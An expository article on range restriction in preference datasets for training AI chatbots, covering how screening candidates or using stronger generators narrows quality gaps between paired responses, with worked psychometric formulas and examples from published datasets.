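# Range restriction in preference datasets built from pre-filtered top candidates

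## How preference data are made and where screening enters

Range restriction is the reduced spread of a variable in a sample that selection has narrowed. Psychologists who study examinations were complaining about its effects by the 1940s, and it can also arise in the preference datasets that companies use to train AI chatbots. A preference dataset consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a judge preferred. If someone removes every response that contains a factual error or incoherent text before the judge sees any, the two responses in a pair will often both be correct and readable, so the judge has to choose between them on other grounds. How much this matters depends on how teams make the data and what the model learns from them.

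### From prompt to label

Teams use preference data mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

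To collect preference data, a team samples several responses to each prompt, which together form the candidate pool. The responses usually come from the policy itself or a closely related model. Lambert explains that each model has its own writing patterns and that preference data work best when they cover the patterns the reward model will later have to score, though he notes that the evidence for this is not well documented. The team then chooses which responses to compare. The simplest method is to draw two. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 had people rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. These choices already affect how much the two responses in a pair differ.

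The judge may be a person or another AI model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, participants saw the query with Response A and Response B side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at Anthropic, where crowdworkers chatted with a model, received two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one.

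Anthropic's scale had eight points and no option for a tie, but the reward model never received that detail. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to reduce the scale to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Meta used the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished. Training therefore normally treats a pair the same whether one response is far better or only slightly better.

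The label is also purely relative. Teams accept this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but can often say with confidence which of two is better. A "chosen" response is therefore not necessarily good, and the two responses may both be wrong or both be right.

### What the reward model learns from a label

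To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two connect. Most use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response ahead by 2 wins 88% of the time, one ahead by 1 wins 73%, and one ahead by 0.1 wins 52.5%. The formula is attractive because it gives a simple training loss, but Zhao warns against treating it as a theory of human values. Real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement.

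The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs in the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.5, 0.12, and 0.88 in the same three cases. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore affect training much less than pairs that it scores about equally or orders against the label.

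The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Zhao states as a proposition that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, and the training data do not fix a zero point below which a response is unacceptable. If screening ensures that both responses in every pair are factually sound, the loss never compares a true statement with a false one. The reward model's treatment of falsehoods must then come from somewhere else, such as the language model it was initialized from.

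The last step puts the scores to work. For each prompt x the policy generates a response y, and developers train it to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model before this training, and β sets how strongly drifting away from that copy is penalized. Zhao derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The rescaling cancels any constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, so only differences matter here as well. But these are now differences among the responses the policy writes, which can include the kind that a screen kept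 out of the training data. Some teams skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which applies the same logistic loss to the policy's own probabilities and also relies only on differences within a prompt.

### Where a screen can act

A screen is any step that removes candidates before comparison. In the most literal kind, a program, a person or another language model removes responses with false statements, broken grammar or incoherent text. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance Seed and the M-A-P group, documents a case in creative writing. Twenty models each produced five responses to every query, and an automated filter discarded about 15% of the responses for factual inconsistencies, serious grammatical errors or clear violations of the prompt before any human scored the rest. The resulting dataset is a benchmark for testing reward models, not training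 data.

Other screens use an overall score. In best-of-N, a team samples N responses and keeps the one that scores highest; in top-k selection, it keeps the best k. AI researchers often call both "rejection sampling", a term statisticians use for a way of drawing samples from a target distribution. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) describes both meanings of the term. An early example of best-of-N is *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. Most of the answers used to train its reward model came from policies that imitated human demonstrations or policies that used this kind of selection. Bai and colleagues likewise used rejection sampling with earlier reward models to gather one of their three batches of data.

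An error screen narrows the range of substance, meaning the correctness, completeness and soundness of the content. A score screen narrows the range of substance and style combined, where style covers length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. A response with middling content can therefore pass a score cutoff because it is polished, but polish would not help it pass a check of its facts alone.

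A pool can also be narrow without any filtering, because the model that generates it has become good. Bai and colleagues collected their final batch from models they retrained roughly every week on fresh feedback. This filled in the upper end of the quality range, as intended, and greatly improved the dataset according to their own reward models' scores. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can get with a pair of answers that ChatGPT once showed him from two test models, which are very close in content. This implicit screen is the hardest of the three to avoid, since teams want responses from their current model and that model keeps improving. It is also the least uniform, because a better model raises the whole pool without a fixed cutoff, and a strong model may still answer a hard prompt correctly in one sample and wrongly in the next.

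Teams also discard whole pairs, which can have the opposite effect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a very large preference dataset, annotators dropped any pair in which they could not tell which response was better. This removes near-ties, where the quality gap is so small that competent judges often disagree, and leaves pairs whose responses differ more in quality.

### Why a team would screen

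Cost is the obvious reason to screen responses before people judge them. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. It seems wasteful to spend that money on having a person notice a wrong date that software could have caught. *Skywork-Reward-V2* similarly sped up annotation by having language models check batches of pairs with objective answers in advance, although a human still read the responses.

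Labelers are not especially good at catching errors, which is a better argument for an error screen than cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under time pressure, and notes that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If a separate fact-check is more reliable than a hurried reader, removing false responses before labeling prevents labels that would train the reward model to favor them.

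Screening also affects the welfare of the people who read the replies. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that they might come across upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the milder task of collecting helpful replies. A safety screen would spare workers some of this content, but it would have defeated the purpose of the harmlessness data, for which the crowdworkers deliberately provoked the model and marked the more harmful of its two replies.

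Finally, a team may simply care about fine distinctions. According to Zhao, if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal or formatting and nothing subtle about truthfulness, but pairs that are too similar can produce noisy and expensive labels. The way training is divided into stages can also encourage a focus on fine distinctions. Lambert characterizes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a separate stage for tasks whose answers a program can verify. A team that divides the work this way might reasonably see no point in using comparisons on plain mistakes, but this is safe only if the other stages deal with those mistakes, including those on open-ended questions that no program can check.

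### Range restriction and a running example

Admission tests are the standard illustration of range restriction. A medical school admits applicants partly on their school grades and later finds that those grades predict its students' exam results poorly. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013), in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, examined six groups of British medical students. The average correlation between a selection measure and later performance was 0.171 among admitted students, while they estimated the true correlation across all applicants at 0.450. Range restriction explains only part of the difference, because the estimate also corrects for unreliable measurement and for the ceiling on top grades.

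In their thought experiment, every admitted student has three As. Grades cannot predict which of these students will do well, because they do not vary, yet nobody would conclude that an applicant with three Es would have done just as well. In 1943 the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people it has selected.

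In preference data, the candidate pool corresponds to the applicants, the screen to the admission decision, substance to the school grades, and the judge's choices to the exam results. Substance may matter greatly to judges across the whole pool and still explain very little of how they choose between two candidates that passed the screen.

A small invented model makes it possible to put numbers on this. It resembles a simulation by Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, who gave simulated students two independent traits, admitted the top 23% and looked at what still predicted their performance. In the version for preference data, the true quality u of a response is

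u = s + 0.3t,

where s is substance and t is style. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 across the candidate pool. The screen keeps the 20% of responses with the highest s and ignores t entirely.

The weight of 0.3 means that one standard deviation of style adds as much to true quality as 0.3 standard deviations of substance, so a judge who picks the clearer of two equally correct responses has made no mistake. Treating style and substance as independent is a simplification, because a model that knows a subject well may also write about it more clearly. Assuming that the screen measures substance perfectly is also a simplification, since no real fact-checker does. The 20% pass rate is a free choice too. It falls between the rates for the filter in *Beyond Correctness*, which let about 85% of responses through, and the best-of-64 selection in *WebGPT*, which kept fewer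 than 2%.

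## How much screening happens in practice

Published accounts of preference datasets describe many ways of cleaning the data, but they almost never describe a fact-check that removes responses before people compare them. Teams more often discard whole pairs after labeling. If the two responses in a pair are nearly equal in quality, it is probably because good models wrote both, rather than because a fact-check removed worse responses.

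### Removing responses and discarding pairs

People use "filtering" to mean both screening candidates, which makes near-ties more common, and discarding pairs that judges could not separate, which removes near-ties.

In the invented model of substance and style, 13% of random pairs from the unscreened pool are near-ties, meaning that their quality gap is below 0.25. If quality is also the score in the Bradley-Terry model, the better response in such a pair wins at most 56% of the time. The strict screen, which keeps the top 20% of responses by substance, raises the share of near-ties to 27%. A lenient screen that keeps the top 85%, about the pass rate of the filter in *Beyond Correctness*, raises it only to 16%. Screening out only the worst responses therefore adds few near-ties, but it still removes the worst errors from the comparisons.

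Discarding near-ties afterwards would reduce all three figures to zero if the labels identified them perfectly, but it would not restore the wrong answers. If a team removes false responses and then drops near-ties, the remaining pairs clearly differ, though never because one response is false and the other true.

### The first large collections

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes filtering prompts to remove duplicates and personal information, but mentions no screening of responses. Most responses came from GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and the rest came from models it had already trained with reinforcement learning.

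Labelers recorded whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning invented information, as one of eleven yes-or-no labels, so OpenAI could have removed the responses that did. But the reward model's loss used only the rankings, so these responses stayed in the data and could rank lower than accurate ones. They did not always rank lower, because OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data.

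Ranking several responses at once also produces pairs with varied quality gaps. If a labeler ranks nine responses without ties, only 8 of the 36 pairs are neighbors in the ranking. Even so, labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about their alignment methods, adds that OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and dropped the ties when it formed pairs.

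Anthropic also screened the data that Bai and colleagues collected. As Chalkidis points out, it included a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. The released dataset of about 160,000 pairs should therefore contain few pairs with the weakest preferences, even though its last batch came from the best models Anthropic had at the time.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, to check a cheaper method that simulates human judges. Both responses in each pair were random samples from the same small version of LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, and some pairs differed only in punctuation or by a few characters. The team told annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference was marginal, and about 18% of the labels fell into the two "slightly better"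 categories. More pairs than that were probably hard to judge, since a single annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The team treated slight preferences like any others in training.

The model in *AlpacaFarm* was weak, so these near-ties had little to do with high quality. Two samples from the same model can be almost the same.

### How the pairs for Llama 2 became closer

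The best public evidence on what happens as a model improves comes from Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to make the responses more diverse.

Annotators had to pick a winner, and they also rated their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last rating could mean that the annotator found the responses about equally good or couldn't tell which was better.

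For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and kept updating the model that wrote the responses. According to the paper's appendix, the share of labels such as "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically over time, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues plot these shares but don't give the percentages. They attribute the change to better models, which made it hard for annotators to choose between "two equally high-quality responses".

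The batches also grew, from about 5,600 comparisons in the first week to 249,000 in the last, and the final four batches contain 55% of all comparisons. Close pairs therefore made up a larger share of the dataset than they would have if Meta had collected the same number of comparisons every week.

Over the same period, though, Meta kept adding annotators and asked them to move from simple prompts to complex ones. The average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words). The trend fits the idea that better models produce closer pairs, but some of it may be because longer answers to harder prompts left annotators unsure even when the two responses differed a great deal.

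Preference pairs may rarely contain the contrast that a team wants to teach, and Meta's safety data are an example. Annotators focused on adversarial prompts, and Meta recorded whether each response was safe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response.

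When Meta compared the finished Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, both models answered some factual questions correctly, and annotators chose Llama 2-Chat for its style. If a screen removed every factually incorrect answer before the comparison, judges would have to choose between correct answers on every factual question, based on style or other qualities.

### Dropping close pairs at Meta and Nvidia

According to Chalkidis, Meta labeled preference pairs for Llama 3 and then discarded those with similar responses. It trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This removes the near-ties that a strong generator produces, but Meta still had to pay people to label them.

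*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on how many pairs such rules remove. For this Nvidia dataset, three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale with three strengths in each direction and no option for a tie, although they could declare that neither response was valid. Nvidia took the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three annotations, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose rounded average was zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

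Another 33% of the pairs that passed the first filter were rated "slightly better". More than half of the pairs that passed therefore had a slight preference or none, and slight preferences still make up about 43% of the final dataset. Nvidia measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw labels to 0.88 after filtering. Part of that rise is automatic, because Nvidia had deleted the annotations that disagreed most.

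The annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one response. Equal scores on a coarse scale do not necessarily mean that a pair is a near-tie, which matters when a team uses such scores to screen responses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's larger successor, with 40,476 pairs. The responses came from 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and two different models wrote the responses in each pair. Before labeling, Nvidia used software and manual review to remove tasks with unsafe prompts or responses. It did not remove factual errors, but encouraged annotators to check the responses' claims online.

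After labeling, Nvidia again dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, and it did not train on pairs that averaged to a tie. It also removed a pair if even one annotator thought neither response was valid. This last rule raises the minimum quality somewhat by removing pairs in which both responses are very bad, but a bad response can stay if the other one is good.

The strength of the labels varied within the dataset. For general, science and coding prompts, most preferences clustered around "better" in one direction or the other. For multilingual prompts, they clustered around zero. The multilingual responses may have been closer in quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that these prompts may have been easier, which would shrink the differences between models. The difference could also come from the annotators, because Translated supplied those for the multilingual prompts, while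 Scale AI supplied the others and may have trained them to make stronger judgments. Reported strength depends partly on who the annotators are and what their employer tells them, so the 18% of slight preferences in *AlpacaFarm* and the 33% in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are not enough to conclude that Nvidia's pairs were closer.

### Screens and AI judges in recent pipelines

The clearest screen in a recent training dataset targets incoherence. For *CHEEMS*, a project by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected responses to Chinese prompts from models of many sizes. Before labeling, they used simple rules to find responses that were abnormally long or contained too many non-Chinese symbols. These rules don't check facts, so a fluent Chinese answer with a false date would pass. The researchers knew the rules would make more mistakes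 on mathematics and code, but preferred to catch as many low-quality responses as possible.

People then labeled responses to about 3,300 prompts, and GPT-4o labeled responses to about 28,000. A reward model trained on the human labels filtered GPT-4o's judgments for consistency. The pipeline therefore filters data both before and after labeling.

The project also built a benchmark with five responses per prompt, in which annotators discarded garbled text as they went. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and the published totals imply that about 29% of these had no clear winner, either because they were tied or because the judgments were circular (people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A). Using a wide range of models makes near-ties less likely but does not eliminate them, since these responses came from models as different as a 1.8-billion-parameter system and GPT-4.

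The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline selects for both hard and easy pairs. Its first stage looks for new pairs that resemble those on which the current reward model makes mistakes or has low confidence, and sends them for further labeling. Low confidence means that the two scores are close, so this should bring in more near-ties, along with pairs that differ clearly in ways the reward model has not learned. The second stage runs at a much larger scale without people and uses two reward models to select pairs whose labels are consistent with their predictions, which favors pairs that are already easy to order.

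AI judges have also made it much cheaper to check the facts in every response. Teams could use these checks to remove false responses before people see them, but in most documented examples they keep the false responses and use them as the rejected responses in comparisons. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and the team combined both kinds into sets of four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was then asked to pick the most accurate response in each set. The team discarded about 30% of the sets because the two AI judges disagreed.

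That disagreement also matters to anyone using a single AI judge as a factual screen. Some of these sets also contained subtle errors that the team had asked models to make. Reward models detected natural mistakes less reliably than these deliberate ones, so artificial mistakes may not fully replace the natural ones that a team screens out.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) puts the fact-check after labeling. Its pipeline takes existing preference pairs from the Skywork project, marks each response as factual or hallucinated, and swaps the label if the preferred response is hallucinated. It also adds artificially corrupted responses and balances the data across combinations of factual and hallucinated responses. This is close to the opposite of a factual screen, since it ensures that many pairs contrast a true response with a false one.

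Chalkidis notes that OpenAI mixed synthetic comparisons about hallucinations into the training data for GPT-4's reward model. The comparisons covered closed-domain tasks, in which the model should rely only on information it has been given.

### How far apart the pairs in open datasets are

Some datasets don't record preference strength, and annotators may have used the scale differently in those that do. An alternative is to score all the responses with one reward model. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this for five open datasets for direct preference optimization. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of the pairs.

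We can't conclude that 20–30% of the labels are mistakes, because the reward model can also be wrong and either order may be reasonable in a near-tie. The reward model's training data also included UltraFeedback, so it may have agreed with that dataset's labels more often than a reward model not trained on them.

The gaps were spread widely in UltraFeedback and in two mixtures from many sources, TuluDPO and ORPO, but centered near zero in HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues formed their HelpSteer2 pairs from average ratings. For its own preference training, Nvidia collected separate preference labels and removed the ties, so the HelpSteer2 result does not describe that data.

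Some of the wide gaps were deliberate. Chosen responses in ORPO had to reach a minimum reward score, which screens one side of each pair and should push the two sides apart. In the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, the dataset's creator made the rejected responses by planting bugs in working code. The reward model agreed with the labels more often on this dataset, as one would expect. Open datasets like these can contain large differences in substance even when strong models wrote the chosen responses.

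Discarding pairs to widen the gaps does not necessarily help. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest gaps, two models they trained averaged 1.1 and 0.7 points lower on benchmarks than with the full dataset. Dropping only the pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points. The first filter probably removed more data, which could explain part of the difference.

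### What companies disclose

Most of the detail above comes from open datasets or from papers that are several years old. Chalkidis read the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The companies mostly explained how people compare responses, but said little about prompt selection or data filtering.

The survey found no information on how much preference data Google collected for Gemini or whether Google filtered it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper briefly refers to the InstructGPT procedure and gives no further information on filtering. Anthropic's later documents mention that workers select preferred outputs and test its models, but omit the detail that Bai and colleagues gave in 2022.

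Among the human-labeled collections described so far, only *Beyond Correctness*, a creative-writing benchmark, has a documented fact-check that removed responses before people compared them. The accounts of InstructGPT, Anthropic's dataset, *AlpacaFarm*, Llama 2, Llama 3, the two Nvidia datasets, *CHEEMS* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* describe no such step. Some companies may well use one without reporting it, especially now that AI judges can check facts cheaply.

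We can't calculate from these accounts how much of the restriction comes from stronger generators, because none of them includes the spread of quality at each step for responses to the same prompts. The change over Llama 2's batches is still the most direct evidence, and it suggests that the effect can be large without any explicit screen. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023. On an easy factual question, a current model may give two correct answers almost every time, so the judge compares the same kind of pair that would remain after a factual screen.

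## What selection does to correlations

Suppose judges' ratings of responses correlate at 0.60 with substance across a whole candidate pool. If a team keeps only the 20% of responses with the most substance and recalculates the correlation, it will get about 0.33, even though the judges care about substance as much as before. This drop follows from what a correlation measures, and statisticians worked out its size more than a century ago.

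### Direct restriction

Restriction is direct when the screen acts on the same attribute whose effect we want to measure. Call the attribute X and the judges' rating Y, and measure both in units of their standard deviation across the pool. If the relationship is linear,

Y = ρX + e,

where ρ is the correlation in the pool and e is everything else that affects the rating. Y has variance 1 and X accounts for ρ² of it, so e has variance 1 − ρ².

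Let u be the ratio of the restricted standard deviation of X to the unrestricted one. After screening, the part of Y that comes from X has variance ρ²u². The screen ignores e, whose variance is still 1 − ρ². Dividing the standard deviation of the part that comes from X by the standard deviation of Y gives the correlation among the survivors:

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If X has a normal distribution, we can calculate u from the share of responses that pass. Let z be the cutoff, and let λ be the height of the normal curve at z divided by that share. The responses that pass have variance 1 + zλ − λ². For the top 20%, z is 0.84 and λ is 1.40, so the variance is 1 + 1.18 − 1.96 = 0.22 and u is its square root, 0.47. With ρ = 0.60, the formula gives 0.28 / 0.85 = 0.33.

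| Share kept | u | Correlation | Variance in ratings that X explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 7% |

Even the lenient screen in the second row removes 36% of the variance in X while removing only 15% of the responses, because those responses all come from the bottom of the range.

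Researchers who test automatic measures of quality have run into the same problem. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) compares software ratings of speech recordings with human listeners' ratings, and reports that the correlations changed significantly within narrower bands of listener ratings. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that metrics for machine-written summaries had low or negative correlations with human judgments when the summarization systems had similar scores, but nearly perfect correlations when the scores were far apart.

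Metrics agree less when they rank outputs within a narrow range of scores, and this depends mainly on the width of the range rather than on how high the scores are. An earlier study of summaries found that metrics disagreed most about the high-scoring ones, and concluded that good outputs are especially hard to rank. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) checked this by dividing the range of scores into equal thirds. On one dataset, two popular metrics had a rank correlation of 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in the middle and 0.33 at the top.

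### Thorndike's correction

Anyone who knows r and u can run the formula backwards:

ρ = r / √(u² + r² − r²u²).

Psychologists call this Thorndike's Case 2 correction, after a 1949 book by Robert Thorndike, although the statistician Karl Pearson had introduced the method in 1903. With r = 0.33 and u = 0.47, it returns the original 0.60. Published versions of the formula are worth checking with an example like this before use. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) omits the square on the ratio of standard deviations, which would give 0.67.

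The correction assumes that the relationship between X and Y is linear, that the variance of e is the same at every level of X, and that selection depends on X alone. Linearity is questionable for preference data. Judges may care much more about whether an answer is right or wrong than about whether it is good or excellent. The slope would then be shallower among the top responses, and a correction based only on them would underestimate the correlation across the pool.

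*Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman, 1983) tested how well the corrections work when their assumptions fail. Gross and Fleischman used test scores from 913 schoolchildren to build six datasets that violated linearity or equal variance, then selected pupils in five ways. When selection did not depend on the predictor alone, the corrected correlation was off by up to 14% with 90% of the pupils kept, and by up to 37% with 70% kept.

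In five of the six datasets, the corrected correlation was consistently closer to the true value than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, the relationship became steeper at high scores and the scatter around it became smaller, and the correction overshot so far that the uncorrected correlation was usually more accurate.

### Indirect restriction

A screen rarely acts on exactly the attribute we care about. Le and Schmidt's *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* describes restriction in personnel research as almost always indirect, meaning that selection acts on a third variable related to the two under study. Factual screens also restrict range indirectly, because a fact-checking program removes responses based on its estimate of their accuracy.

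Indirect restriction usually lowers a correlation less than direct restriction does. If a checker's score correlates at 0.8 with true substance and the team keeps the top 20% by that score, the standard deviation of substance falls to 0.71 of its original value, compared with 0.47 for a perfect checker. The correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.47 instead of 0.33. This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes have no separate link to judges' preferences, which is similar to an assumption in the method that Le and Schmidt tested. The assumption would fail if confident wording misled both the checker and the judges.

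Selection can also make the better of two predictors look like the worse one. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) gives an example in which a test used for selection correlates at 0.50 with performance, and a second test correlates at 0.45 with performance and at 0.50 with the first test. Among the top 20% on the first test, the first test's correlation with performance falls to 0.26 and the second's falls to 0.32, so someone who saw only this group would wrongly recommend the second test.

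A team that uses screened data to learn what judges value could underestimate the importance of substance. In an invented model where true quality is substance plus 0.3 times style, substance accounts for 92% of the variance in true quality across the pool, and style accounts for 8%. After a screen keeps the top 20% by substance, the shares are 71% and 29%, although style affects the quality of a response no more than before.

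### Selection on a combined score

Many pipelines select on an overall score that combines several attributes, which can produce a correlation where none existed. Suppose substance and style are independent, and a team adds their scores with equal weight and keeps the top 20% of candidates. A candidate with weak substance can pass only if its style is excellent, and vice versa, so substance and style become negatively correlated among the candidates kept.

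We can find the size of this correlation by looking at the sum of the two attributes and the difference between them. For independent normal attributes with equal variance, the sum and the difference are also independent. Selection cuts the variance of the sum to 0.22 of its original value and leaves the variance of the difference alone. The correlation between the attributes works out as

(0.22 − 1) / (0.22 + 1) = −0.64.

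Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 applicants and found a correlation of −0.71 among the 200 with the highest totals, a little more extreme than the theoretical value. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) reports a correlation of −0.47 among the top half, exactly as the same calculation predicts.

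They also give an example from Belgian medical and dental schools. Among 1,787 students who had passed an entrance exam, scores in science knowledge and general cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, which is surprisingly low for two such tests. The schools had selected students on a composite that included both scores. Correcting for this selection raised the correlation to 0.46, but the ordinary formula for direct restriction would have raised it only to 0.16.

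Separate cutoffs reduce correlations much less than a cutoff on a combined score. When two predictors correlated at 0.50 in the full group, Sackett and colleagues found that selecting the top half on their sum reduced the correlation to 0.05. Removing the weakest people on one predictor and then the weakest of the rest on the other reduced it only to 0.35. If two attributes start out independent, they stay independent after separate cutoffs or a cutoff on just one of them. A fact check followed by a formatting check therefore creates no trade-off between independent measures of substance and style, but selecting on the average of the two does create one.

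The size of the drop also depends on the weights. In the same simulations, the correlation fell to 0.13 instead of 0.05 when one predictor had three times the weight of the other, and to 0.25 when it had ten times the weight. In the invented model, whose weights are 1 and 0.3, keeping the top 20% by true quality would produce a correlation of −0.42 between substance and style.

Selection can reverse the sign of a correlation when it weights substance and style equally. In the invented model, style correlates with true quality at 0.29 across the whole pool, but at −0.41 among the top 20% by the sum of substance and style. The sign changes because the most stylish of the selected responses tend to have the weakest substance. Improving the style of any one of these responses would still improve its quality.

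When a score averages more attributes, selecting on it narrows the spread of each one less. If a score combines four independent attributes equally, keeping the top 20% leaves each with about 90% of its original standard deviation and makes any two correlate at −0.24. A team that checked the spread of one attribute at a time could easily miss the correlation.

The same effect probably explains part of what Bhandari and colleagues found. They sorted summaries into thirds by the average of all the metrics, and that alone would have reduced the agreement between metrics.

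### Why the slope can survive

The slope of a regression, the average change in Y for each unit increase in X, equals the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Direct selection on X multiplies both by u², so the slope stays the same. Dunbar and Linn illustrate this with 5,000 simulated people. When they kept the top half on X, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.398, but the regression line did not change.

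Reward models learn something closer to slopes than to correlations, because they estimate how much each feature of a response should add to its score. Screening responses on substance therefore doesn't by itself lead the model to treat substance as unimportant. If the model is correctly specified, its estimated weights on substance and style are still right on average.

A model is correctly specified only if it includes every attribute that affects both selection and the judges' ratings, gives the relationship the right shape, and measures the attributes accurately. Noise in the measure of substance shrinks the estimated weight on substance towards zero. In the example where selection weights substance and style equally, a regression on both attributes would recover the judges' weights of 1 and 0.3, but a regression on style alone would give style a negative weight.

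Dunbar and Linn also show how selection on a third variable can change the slope. Their third variable correlates at 0.90 with X and 0.60 with Y. Calculated from these correlations, the slope of Y on X falls from 0.60 to about 0.53 when only the top half on the third variable is kept. Keeping only the top half on the outcome, Y, lowers the slope more, to 0.28, although the correlation is about 0.41, the same as when selection acts on X.

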